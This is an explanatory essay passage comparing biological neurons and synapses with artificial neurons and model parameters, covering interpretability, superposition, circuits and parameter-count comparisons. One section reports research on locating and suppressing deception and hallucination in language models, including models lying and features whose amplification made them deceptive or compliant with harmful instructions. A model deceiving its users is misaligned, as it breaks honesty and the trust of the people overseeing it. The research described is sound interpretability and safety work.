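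One ordinary artificial neuron still can't reproduce the cell's behaviour, though. Spieler and colleagues' ELM neuron is itself a small network. It needed between 10 and 20 memory units for accurate predictions, and the fit became much worse without the hidden layer. The branch version also does worse without information about which synapses are neighbours. The number of parameters needed depends on how close a fit is required.

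### How much of the complexity does any work?

Even a perfect measure of how hard a neuron is to imitate would include behaviour the brain doesn't use. In the same forum thread, Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, gave the example of a transistor. Describing a real transistor takes three equations with 22 parameters, to a first approximation, but a digital chip uses it only as an on-off switch. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compared the neuron to a falling leaf, whose path takes a lot of computation to predict even though the leaf computes nothing useful.

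St Jules answered that a biological neuron can compute more complex or more varied functions of its inputs than an artificial one. Kokotajlo took this to mean that a neuron, unlike a leaf, can perform different calculations depending on the strengths of its synapses. They eventually agreed that the study is weak evidence that biological neurons do more useful computing than artificial ones. If one artificial neuron had been enough to imitate the biological neuron, the study would have nearly ruled this out.

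The size of the network needed to stand in for a neuron depends heavily on how precisely the timing of pulses matters. Beniaguev and colleagues note that a prediction that is consistently one millisecond late counts as wrong at every pulse, even though it may be very good. In 2003, researchers who required less precise timing found that a two-layer network could stand in for a pyramidal neuron. If the brain ignores most differences of a millisecond, this smaller network may better represent what the cell contributes. ELSC leaves to future work the question of which of the cell's capabilities the brain actually uses.

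A brain cell is also much less flexible in learning than an artificial network of 900 units, which can adjust all its weights to suit a new task. In Beniaguev and colleagues' comparison, learning in the cell changes only the first layer, where the synapses are. The later layers stay fixed because they represent the cell's built-in behaviour.

### Was the simple neuron a mistake?

The study offers little support for Romero's charge, because the network that imitated the cell consisted of simple artificial neurons. Enough of them can do what the complicated cell does, so their simplicity affects how many a system needs but doesn't limit what the system can do. Romero himself notes that such units underlie systems that beat people at chess, coding and mathematics.

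Romero has better evidence in work by Albert Gidon and colleagues, who reported in 2020 that single dendrites of human neurons can compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An artificial neuron that compares a weighted sum with a threshold can't do that, but three of them in two layers can. The result therefore supports a factor of about three, rather than the hundredfold gap he draws from it.

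More complex units might still make AI better or more efficient. Idan Segev, another of the three researchers, called for replacing each unit in today's networks with a small deep network, while the neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Quanta that it was an open question whether this would help. The ELM neuron provides some evidence for Segev's proposal. In one test, a model receives an image as a sequence of about 16,000 pixels and must determine whether a path connects two dots. A single ELM neuron with about 100,000 parameters got 77% right, and a standard transformer did not learn the task. However, two larger networks designed for long sequences, S4 and Mega, scored 88% and 98%. Slowly fading memory seems to help with such tasks, but engineers can build it into a network without copying a biological neuron.

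### Where the complexity of cells matters

Comparing two biological cells is safer than comparing a cell with an artificial neuron. In Medical Xpress (2021), Segev proposed using layer counts to compare a mouse's nerve cell with a human one. The same kind of network would imitate both, so a poor match between network and cell would affect both counts, though perhaps not equally. The test with and without NMDA receptors makes the same kind of comparison, and is good evidence that these receptors account for much of the cell's complexity.

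The complexity of neurons also affects estimates of how much computation a brain performs. If a network that imitates a neuron uses each parameter once per millisecond, the original imitator needs about 10 billion multiplications a second for each neuron, and the 8,104-parameter Branch-ELM needs about 8 million. In the forum thread, Kokotajlo assumed 100,000 parameters per neuron and arrived at 10¹⁷ operations a second for the whole brain, but his figures multiply to 10¹⁹. Estimates made this way should at least start from the imitator that needs the least computation.

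There are reasons to expect that simulating a biological neuron takes only a modest amount of computation. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter*, Pearlmutter was sympathetic to the idea that the tree shape of dendrites limits how much computation they can add. Signals in a tree only merge on their way to the cell body, so the number of merging points can't exceed the number of inputs, whereas in a fully connected network every unit interacts with every unit in the next layer. The success of Branch-ELM, which just adds up the signals within each branch, fits this idea. Adding a factor of 1,000 to an existing forecast can also count the greater power of biological neurons twice. St Jules later noted that the forecast he had in mind already assumed that they are more powerful than artificial ones.

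The detail matters most to people who want to simulate a brain, because they have to reproduce what its cells do even if a different design could work without it. For them, a network that imitates a cell is a practical tool. *NOBLE* (2025) describes one that reproduces detailed models of human cortical cells 4,200 times faster than standard methods. Its developers also checked it against recordings from human tissue, but only for the voltage response to a current injected directly into the cell, which is simpler than input through thousands of separate synapses. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) extends the method from a single neuron to a whole type of cell.

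## Neuron as the carrier of an idea

People also treat neurons as units of meaning. They reason that a brain cell stands for something, so each neuron in a model should too, and a dangerous trait such as deceit might be located in a single neuron, which engineers could find and remove. That would make AI much easier to control, because researchers can record every neuron in a model and switch any of them off. But removing the neuron would work only if deceit were located nowhere else in the model and the neuron did nothing else important.

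### The grandmother cell

The idea of removing a thought by removing cells began as a joke. As Barwich recounts in *The Value of Failure in Science* (2019), the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told MIT students in 1969 about a fictional Russian neurosurgeon who treated the hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*. Portnoy had a troubled relationship with his mother, so the surgeon cut out the cells that encoded her. Portnoy still understood what a mother was, but lost everything he associated with his own. The surgeon then moved on to grandmother cells.

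Lettvin was mocking the idea, but the term caught on because it fitted what neuroscientists were finding. Single cells in the visual system responded only to particular inputs, and cells at later stages were more selective than cells at earlier ones. It was easy to imagine a cell at the final stage that responds to one person. Barwich argues that the idea failed mainly because it was too vague, not because an experiment refuted it. Nobody settled whether such a cell would respond to one particular grandmother or to any grandmother, or whether it would respond to her voice or perfume as well as her face.

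Recordings from people with epilepsy, who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, later revealed cells that closely resembled Lettvin's. The most famous fired in response to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other people and places, according to *Toward Reflective Spiking Neural Networks Exploiting Memristive Devices*. But the same cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. *A theory of the brain* describes a cell that responded to both the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower, and another that responded to both a spider and a snake.

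These cells are also fairly easy to find, which suggests that many cells respond to each person, because a few electrodes would be very unlikely to hit the only Aniston cell in a brain. Removing the recorded cell would therefore probably not have stopped the patient from recognising her, so recordings from the brain give little reason to hope that removing one cell can remove an idea.

### Single-concept neurons in models

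In early work on artificial networks, researchers found neurons with a clear meaning. In 2017, OpenAI researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. When they fixed its value, the network wrote reviews in the matching tone. Other researchers found that some neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responded to curves at particular angles. They found similar neurons in other networks.

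*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites the curve detectors as well-documented examples of clean neurons, but adds that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) gives examples from another image classifier. One neuron responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. These things lack an obvious connection like the one between Aniston and Kudrow, who appeared in the same show.

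OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, only 5,203 of the neurons (under 2%) got an explanation that accounted for more than half of the variation in their activity. GPT-4 may have missed the meaning of some of the others, but probably not of nearly all of them.

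### Three features in two neurons

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with three colours and two neurons. If red had the first neuron and blue the second, there would be nowhere to put green. Instead, each colour gets a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

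- red = (1, 0)
- green = (−0.5, 0.87)
- blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number is the first neuron's activity, and the second number is the second neuron's. To keep the example simple, these neurons can have negative values. The first neuron responds to all three colours and the second to both green and blue, so neither stands for a single colour.

A later layer can measure how much red is present by multiplying each of the two activities by the matching entry of the red direction and adding the results. If only red is present, this gives 1. The same calculation with the green direction gives 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and blue also gives −0.5. These overlaps are false signals, but they are negative, so a cut-off that turns negative numbers into zero removes them.

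| Colours present | Activity of the two neurons | Red, green and blue before the cut-off | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Green | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Red and green | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two equally strong colours are present, they interfere, and each reads as half its true strength. If red is at full strength and green at half, green reads as zero. When all three are present in equal amounts, they cancel out.

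Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for this arrangement, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. It helps when the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent, because they then rarely interfere with each other. The researchers trained a small network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

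Suppose that green in the example stands for deceit. Switching off the second neuron changes both deceit, which was (−0.5, 0.87), and blue to (−0.5, 0). The two become indistinguishable, and both register at quarter strength whenever either is present. Switching off the first neuron instead leaves deceit at three-quarters strength and removes red entirely. Switching off either neuron therefore fails to remove deceit alone.

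Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network is short of neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that rotating the directions that represent features can also produce them. For example, two features stored across two neurons as (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) don't overlap, yet both neurons respond to both features.

Solinsky and Pakhomov partly blame the word "neuron" for the early confusion. They argue that researchers "erroneously bestowed" on artificial neurons the status of biological ones, which are real objects that scientists can measure and manipulate. They are clearly right about some parts of a model. Rotating the vectors that pass between a transformer's layers, and adjusting the weights to match, would not change the output, so a single entry in those vectors is no more natural a unit than any other direction. Neurons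 in the feed-forward layers are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Elhage and colleagues say that such neurons form a privileged basis, which encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

### Looking for directions instead

If features are directions, researchers have to find the directions without knowing the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that they train for this purpose on recordings of a model's activity. It converts each recorded vector into a much longer list of numbers, 32 times as long in Solinsky and Pakhomov's work, and sets all but a few dozen of them to zero. It then tries to rebuild the original vector *h* as a sum:

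*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *z* is a number from the list, and each *d* is a direction the autoencoder has learned. Training adjusts the directions and the weights that produce the list to minimise the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt vector. The autoencoder has to find directions that recur because the limit on nonzero numbers stops it from copying each neuron into its own slot. In the colour example, if only one colour appears at a time, every recording lies along one of three lines, and an autoencoder with three slots does best by learning those lines.

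Anthropic used this method on its model Claude 3 Sonnet and extracted up to 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a version of a report Anthropic first released in 2024, compares 100 random features with 100 random neurons and finds the features considerably easier to interpret. For another sample of features, the researchers found the neuron whose activity best matched each feature, and saw almost no resemblance in meaning between the two.

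But a feature can be easy to interpret even if the model doesn't use it. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the directions belong to the model rather than the autoencoder.

### Circuits made of neurons

By this point many researchers had given up on neurons as a unit for tracing circuits, the small sets of connected parts that account for a particular behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) showed that these researchers had given up too early.

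They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. For example, the model should continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does", not "do". To test a proposed circuit, they replaced the activity of everything outside it with average values and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. They also replaced the circuit's own activity with average values to see whether the preference disappeared.

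Arora and colleagues first changed what counted as a neuron. Earlier studies had compared learned features with the entries of the shorter vector that a feed-forward layer passes on, each of which mixes the outputs of all the layer's neurons. Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves and got circuits about 100 times smaller. This fits the idea of a privileged basis, since the nonlinear function acts on the neurons and not on the shorter vector. Much of the case against neurons in circuit tracing therefore rested on measurements of the shorter vector.

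The second change was how they picked the neurons that matter. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activity in small steps between its values for two inputs and adds up the estimated effect on the answer. It is slow, and its estimates are noisy in deep models. They switched to RelP, which freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at their values for the current input. The rest of the calculation is then linear, so RelP needs only one backward pass through the model, while their version of integrated gradients needs ten. They used the frozen model only to choose neurons and ran the final tests on the original model.

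With both changes, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and a circuit of learned features needed about as many parts. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model, whereas an autoencoder only approximates it and leaves an error that nobody can interpret.

Arora and colleagues then asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting just one neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model's top answer the state instead of its capital.

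That is good evidence that a single neuron can matter a great deal. It doesn't support the idea of a grandmother cell, because a circuit can be small even if each neuron in it also does other work. For example, one of the neurons in the "say Austin" group has the automatic description "words ending in 'un'". Two hundred neurons is also a lot for simple grammar, and the researchers say their fuller circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

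*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, a follow-up from October 2026, narrows the gap between the two approaches. It examines transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what a feed-forward layer computes. Many of the features they learn correspond to individual neurons. When researchers retrain a transcoder from a different random start, some features change, and most of those that change don't match a neuron. Learned features still score higher than neurons on standard tests of interpretability. The poor match between features and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet need not contradict the closer match in transcoders, since Anthropic's autoencoder decomposed the vector that passes between layers, not the computation of one feed-forward layer.

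### Training neurons to be readable

Researchers can also train a model so that its neurons are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left. Each neuron then had few connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

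On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits in these models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One neuron responded to both types of opening mark, and another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention step used the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

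Another circuit determined how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal over the text so far. Leo Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from this that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would cause the model to make errors, and that a very long list would dilute the signal. Correct predictions about new inputs are much stronger evidence than a plausible label on a neuron.

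Even so, some of the neurons and channels in these circuits still responded to more than one thing. So far, the models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the researchers don't expect such models to reach the frontier. Readable neurons are therefore possible, but ordinary training doesn't reliably produce them.

### The transistor that stopped one game

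Switching off a neuron may stop a behaviour, but this does not prove that the neuron was there for that behaviour. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed the problem with this inference in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment on a simulation of the processor in an early Atari games console, which has 3,510 transistors. The researchers disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the machine could still start three games: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two.

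A neuroscientist who found a brain cell like that might call it a *Donkey Kong* cell. But the transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of the addition of two binary digits, and none is specialised for a game. Presumably one game needed a certain operation while starting up and the other two did not. A fourth game might have needed it as well. The experiment shows that the game depends on the transistor, and the lesion fallacy is to infer from this that the transistor's function is to run that game.

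Watching the transistors without disabling them was no more reliable. The activity of a few transistors was strongly related to the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, but Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that these transistors did not directly control it.

They caution that brains differ from processors in many ways, and so do language models. But the logical point applies to any system whose parts serve several purposes, whether or not it resembles a processor. For example, the "say a capital" neuron's effect on questions about state capitals doesn't show what it does in other text. Conversely, if several neurons in a language model carry the same information, removing one may have no effect even though the model was using it.

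### Neurons for hallucination and deceit

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) reported that fewer than one in 1,000 of a model's neurons are enough to predict when it will hallucinate, meaning state something false as fact. The paper argued for studying single neurons partly by comparison with neuroscience, where work on individual cells has shaped theories of learning and memory.

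The researchers asked models each trivia question ten times, and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups by the neurons' contributions, with a penalty that pushed it to use as few neurons as possible. In Gemma 3 27B, this classifier judged 83.6% of new trivia answers correctly, compared with 65.2% for a classifier that used the same number of random neurons. The method usually worked on other kinds of question too. However, for Llama 3.1 8B on questions about things that don't exist, it scored 43.1%, worse than the classifier that used random neurons.

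When Cheng Gao and colleagues amplified these neurons, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, give in to a user who wrongly corrected them, and follow harmful instructions. The researchers concluded that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply. If so, "hallucination neuron" is a misleading name, much like "*Donkey Kong* transistor". They also say that simply suppressing the neurons is not enough to control hallucination without making the model less helpful.

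Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two smaller models. They too could detect hallucinations with a handful of neurons, in one case 9 out of 348,160. But when they switched those nine off, the share of correct answers fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, rather than rising as one would hope from a cure for hallucination. They counted refusals as wrong, so part of the drop may come from the model declining to answer more often, but the effect is small either way.

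They also tested whether these neurons were special. The search selected 22 neurons in one model across three sets of questions, and the activity of 19 closely tracked that of neurons outside the selection. No neuron appeared in all three selections, and repeating the search on resampled data often picked different ones. Much of this is explained by the penalty for using more neurons. If ten thermometers hang in the same room, a method designed to use as few as possible will pick one more or less arbitrarily. Yet a classifier trained on one set of questions still worked on the others, so the signal is real but spread over many neurons.

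This matters much more for removing an idea than for detecting it. A monitor can rely on any neuron that carries the signal, but deleting that neuron does not necessarily remove the idea from the network.

Research on deception supports the same conclusion. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that separates deceptive from honest arguments, removed it, and searched again in what was left. They found about 20 such directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in some larger ones. Some of these may accompany deception without helping to cause it. *Rift* (2026) reports a direction that separated lies from honest answers well, but subtracting it from a small model that was lying failed to restore the truth in all eight attempts.

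The most encouraging result comes from *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026), which identifies 112 features related to deception in a model with 4 billion parameters. Suppressing the ten most common ones made every deceptive response in the test honest. Amplifying them made 21% of honest responses deceptive, but it also made half of the deceptive responses honest. The second effect is odd if the features simply control how deceptive the model is, and it suggests that strong changes may partly just disrupt the model. The result is still a reason to think that researchers can suppress some deceptive behaviour from inside the model, although it took ten learned features rather than one neuron. A developer using the method would need to check that the model stays honest on prompts unlike those in the test and can still do other tasks.

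## Synapse: comparing parameter counts with the brain's connections

People often compare a model's parameters to the brain's synapses. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and a large language model has about a trillion parameters. Some people concluded that a model with 100 trillion parameters would be close to a human mind. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation, instead argued that if a model knows more than a person does but has only a hundredth as many connections, it may be better at learning.

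### The rumour about GPT-4

In August 2021 the chip maker Cerebras announced what it called the first "brain-scale" AI system. Cerebras (2021) described parameters as "synapse equivalents" and said that its new computer could support models with 120 trillion of them. The claim was about memory capacity. The system could hold 2.4 petabytes, or 20 bytes per parameter, but nobody had trained a model of that size. TechRadar nevertheless ran the headline *The world's largest chip is creating AI networks larger than the human brain*.

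The same month, Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, told Wired that OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, would have about 100 trillion parameters and would take several years. GPT-3 had 175 billion. Alberto Romero, a newsletter writer, wrote an article about the remark and put the number in its title. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, he accepted part of the blame for what followed. He had dropped Feldman's "about" and changed "several years" to "a few years".

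Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied the number soon afterwards at an online meetup with about 250 people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI*, he said that a model of that size was a long way off, that GPT-4 was not meant to be that large, and that people would be surprised by how much AI could improve without more parameters. But he wanted the conversation kept off the record, and the only public summary was removed at his request. Romero published a correction in April 2022. It drew about 200,000 views, twice as many as his original article, but did not stop the rumour.

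The rumour grew much bigger after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Two pictures comparing the sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-4 reached five million views on Twitter. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* quotes one post's claim that GPT-4 would make ChatGPT "look like a toy".

Sirisha, in *Will GPT-4 Be a Massive Language Model That Can Imitate Human Brain*, reasoned that GPT-4 would have as many synapses as a person, which raised hopes of human-like language. Richards (2023), in *ChatGPT Poised for Upgrade*, told readers to think of parameters as neurons, but a few sentences later matched the 100 trillion parameters to the brain's connections. These two comparisons give very different results, because the brain has over 1,000 synapses for every neuron. If a parameter were like a neuron, GPT-3 would already have had twice as many neurons as a human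 brain.

Altman publicly denied the claim in a January 2023 interview, calling it "complete bullshit", as Futurism reported. GPT-4 appeared that March. OpenAI didn't publish its size, but The Decoder's *GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters* relays a report by the news site Semafor, based on eight anonymous sources, that the model had one trillion. By that figure, the rumour was wrong by a factor of about 100. GPT-4 was still a large advance on its predecessor.

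### Hinton's argument from one trillion connections

In a 2023 interview described in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023), Geoffrey Hinton said the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion connections. He said GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, so perhaps it had a much better learning algorithm than people do. He repeated the argument on television in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), saying that chatbots seem to have "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections."

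The argument needs four premises:

- The model has about a hundredth as many connections as the brain.
- The model knows far more than a person.
- A connection in the model and a connection in the brain are comparable places to store knowledge.
- Nothing else, such as a difference in what each had the chance to learn, explains the gap in knowledge.

Hinton stated the numbers and the gap in knowledge between the model and the brain, but not the other premises. If all four premises hold, the model stores tens of thousands of times as much knowledge per connection as the brain does.

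The argument was part of a larger change in Hinton's views. In MIT CBMM's *CBMM10 Panel*, he said he had believed for 50 years that AI would work a bit better if it were a bit more like the brain, but "I no longer really believe that." He still credited neuroscience with the basic idea that big networks of simple units can learn by changing the strengths of their connections. But he now suspected that digital systems were a better form of intelligence, one that uses too much energy to have evolved. Part of their advantage is that many identical copies of a model can run at once.

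### How much each has read

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a different explanation on the same panel. He compared the internet to the coal and oil that fuelled the Industrial Revolution. He said the internet turned out to contain far more information than anyone had realised, and large models could draw on all of it.

Large language models are trained on far more text than a person could read. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for two hours every day gets through about 660 million words in 60 years. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, according to LifeArchitect's *The Memo* (2023). At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is 225 billion words, or about 340 such lifetimes of reading. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a figure of 14.8 trillion tokens for its model, or about 17,000 lifetimes.

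Given these figures, Hinton's comparison can make either learner look better, depending on whether one divides what each knows by connections or by words read. Suppose a model knows 500 times as much as a person and has read 17,000 times as much. The model has then learned 50,000 times as much per connection, but the person has learned 34 times as much per word read. Both calculations are crude, since people also learn by looking, listening and doing, and nobody has a good measure of how much anyone knows.

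The comparison would be fairer if the model learned from about as many words as a person does. In the BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, teams train language models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by the age of 13. The best entries did well on tests of grammar, but they could not have known hundreds of times more than a person, because most of the facts a chatbot can recite don't appear in so little text.

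Hinton responded on the panel to the charge that models need too much data. He said people had been comparing an MIT undergraduate with an untrained network, and that the difference is much smaller if the undergraduate and a trained language model both get a few examples of a new task. That is a fair point about how quickly a trained model can learn a task, but it doesn't show that backpropagation needs few examples. The argument about connections was about getting knowledge into the parameters, and a model that learns from examples in its context window doesn't change its parameters.

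By 2026 Hinton was making the comparison differently. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he was asked whether AIs are better at learning than people and said they are "solving a slightly different problem from us." A person has 100 trillion connections and lives for two or three billion seconds, which gives tens of thousands of connections per second of experience. A language model has about 1% as many connections and thousands of times as much experience. He said backpropagation is very good at packing a lot of knowledge into few connections, whereas a brain has to learn as much as it can from each experience. He took this as one reason to think the brain may not use backpropagation.

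This later version is much stronger because it accounts for the difference in text and no longer implies that one method would win at both tasks.

### One parameter, many places

Hinton's third premise, that synapses and parameters are comparable, also has problems. A model can use the same parameter in many places, whereas a synapse joins one particular cell to another.

In his 2026 interview, Hinton described a neuron that detects a vertical edge in an image. It has positive connections to three pixels in a column and negative connections to the three pixels beside them, so it responds when the left side is brighter than the right. The brain, roughly speaking, has separate detectors of this kind for thousands of positions. Covering 10,000 positions with separate six-pixel detectors would take 60,000 connections. A convolutional network, the kind that LeCun used to read handwritten digits,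 stores the six weights once and applies them at every position. It therefore has only six parameters for what could be counted as 60,000 connections.

The usual comparison counts connections in the brain but parameters in the model. A transformer applies the same matrices to every token, so it can use one parameter many times. If a model with a trillion parameters uses all of them for each token, it performs about 1,000 trillion multiplications to read a text of 1,000 tokens, or about ten for every synapse in the brain.

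Sharing parameters matters less for language, because people hear or read words one after another and can also use the same synapses for each word. The difference between brains and models is greatest in vision, where the brain processes the whole image at once and needs many copies of similar circuits. A good part of the brain's 100 trillion synapses may therefore be repetition that a model doesn't need.

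Many recent models also have two parameter counts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer consists of many smaller networks called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. These counts equal 0.7% and 0.04% of the number of synapses in the brain. The total better indicates how much the model can store, while the smaller count better indicates how much computation it does. Most of a brain's connections are also idle at any given moment, so comparing a model's active parameters with all of a brain's synapses would be unfair.

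Unlike a model's parameters, synapses change during use, so they can hold temporary information as well as lasting knowledge. Hinton calls the artificial version "fast weights". He said at MIT that the idea had not caught on because today's hardware gets its efficiency from applying the same weights to many cases at once.

### Bits per parameter and per synapse

Researchers have made separate estimates of how many bits of information a parameter and a synapse can hold. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

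In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies containing a precisely known amount of information. The models could store about two bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when it appeared 100 times. Mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts stored slightly less per parameter, although they used less than a tenth of their parameters for each token.

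In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random sequences of tokens. Random text has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. As they added more text, the amount memorised stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

The best-known estimate of how much information a synapse can hold comes from Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic Upper Bound on the Variability of Synaptic Plasticity*. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny piece of a rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Sometimes the same axon made two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses had received the same signals, so any difference in their sizes indicated how imprecisely the brain sets synapse size. The differences were small enough that the full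 range of sizes had room for about 26 distinguishable steps, so a synapse could hold up to 4.7 bits (2^4.7 ≈ 26). A later analysis by some of the same researchers gave between 4.1 and 4.6 bits.

The table applies these estimates to a model with a trillion parameters and a brain with 100 trillion synapses.

| What is counted for the model | Model | Brain at 4.7 bits per synapse | Brain divided by model |
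|---|---|---|---|
| Facts it can store (2 bits per parameter) | 2 trillion bits | 470 trillion bits | 235 |
| Random text it can memorise (3.6 bits) | 3.6 trillion bits | 470 trillion bits | 131 |
| The stored numbers themselves (16 bits) | 16 trillion bits | 470 trillion bits | 29 |

The last row is included because the synapse estimate differs in kind from the first two parameter estimates. Bartol and colleagues estimated how many distinguishable sizes synapses have, but did not test what an animal could remember. The closest equivalent for a model is the precision of its stored numbers, often 16 bits. Nobody has measured how many bits of usable knowledge a living brain holds per synapse, so the brain's storage advantage could be anywhere in this range or outside it.

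People seem to fill very little of this space with facts they can report. In *How Much Do People Remember?*, the psychologist Thomas Landauer (1986) used memory experiments to estimate how fast people take in and lose lasting information, and arrived at about a billion bits for a lifetime. Bartol and colleagues' estimate implies that the brain's synapses could hold 470,000 times as much. Synapses also have to support sight, movement, habits and everything else that Landauer's experiments didn't test, but the gap is so large that their number is unlikely to be what limits a person's general knowledge. Time is a more plausible limit, and if so, dividing what a person knows by 100 trillion synapses is a poor measure of how well the brain learns.

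### Better scores from fewer parameters

Even an accurate comparison of storage would be a poor guide to ability. DeepMind trained its language model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) introduced Chinchilla, another DeepMind model, with only 70 billion parameters but 1.4 trillion training tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the two models needed about the same amount of computation. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5% and Gopher 60%.

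Gopher was four times closer to a brain if parameters are counted as synapses. The result is also relevant to Hinton's argument, because both models learned by backpropagation. The learning algorithm was essentially the same, and training on more text made up for having only a quarter as many connections.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters and training text in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a model with 100 trillion parameters would need 2,000 trillion tokens, about 135 times as many as DeepSeek used. Even if OpenAI could have built a GPT-4 with as many parameters as the brain has synapses, doing so would have been a bad use of money.

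The number of parameters needed for a given score has kept falling. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* notes that the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU in 2022 was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. By 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini passed the same threshold with 3.8 billion, 142 times fewer.

Costs have followed the same trend up to the present. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. Cheaper hardware and better software account for some of this, so models did not necessarily become 750 times smaller. But a forecaster who looked only at parameter counts would have missed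 the drop in cost.

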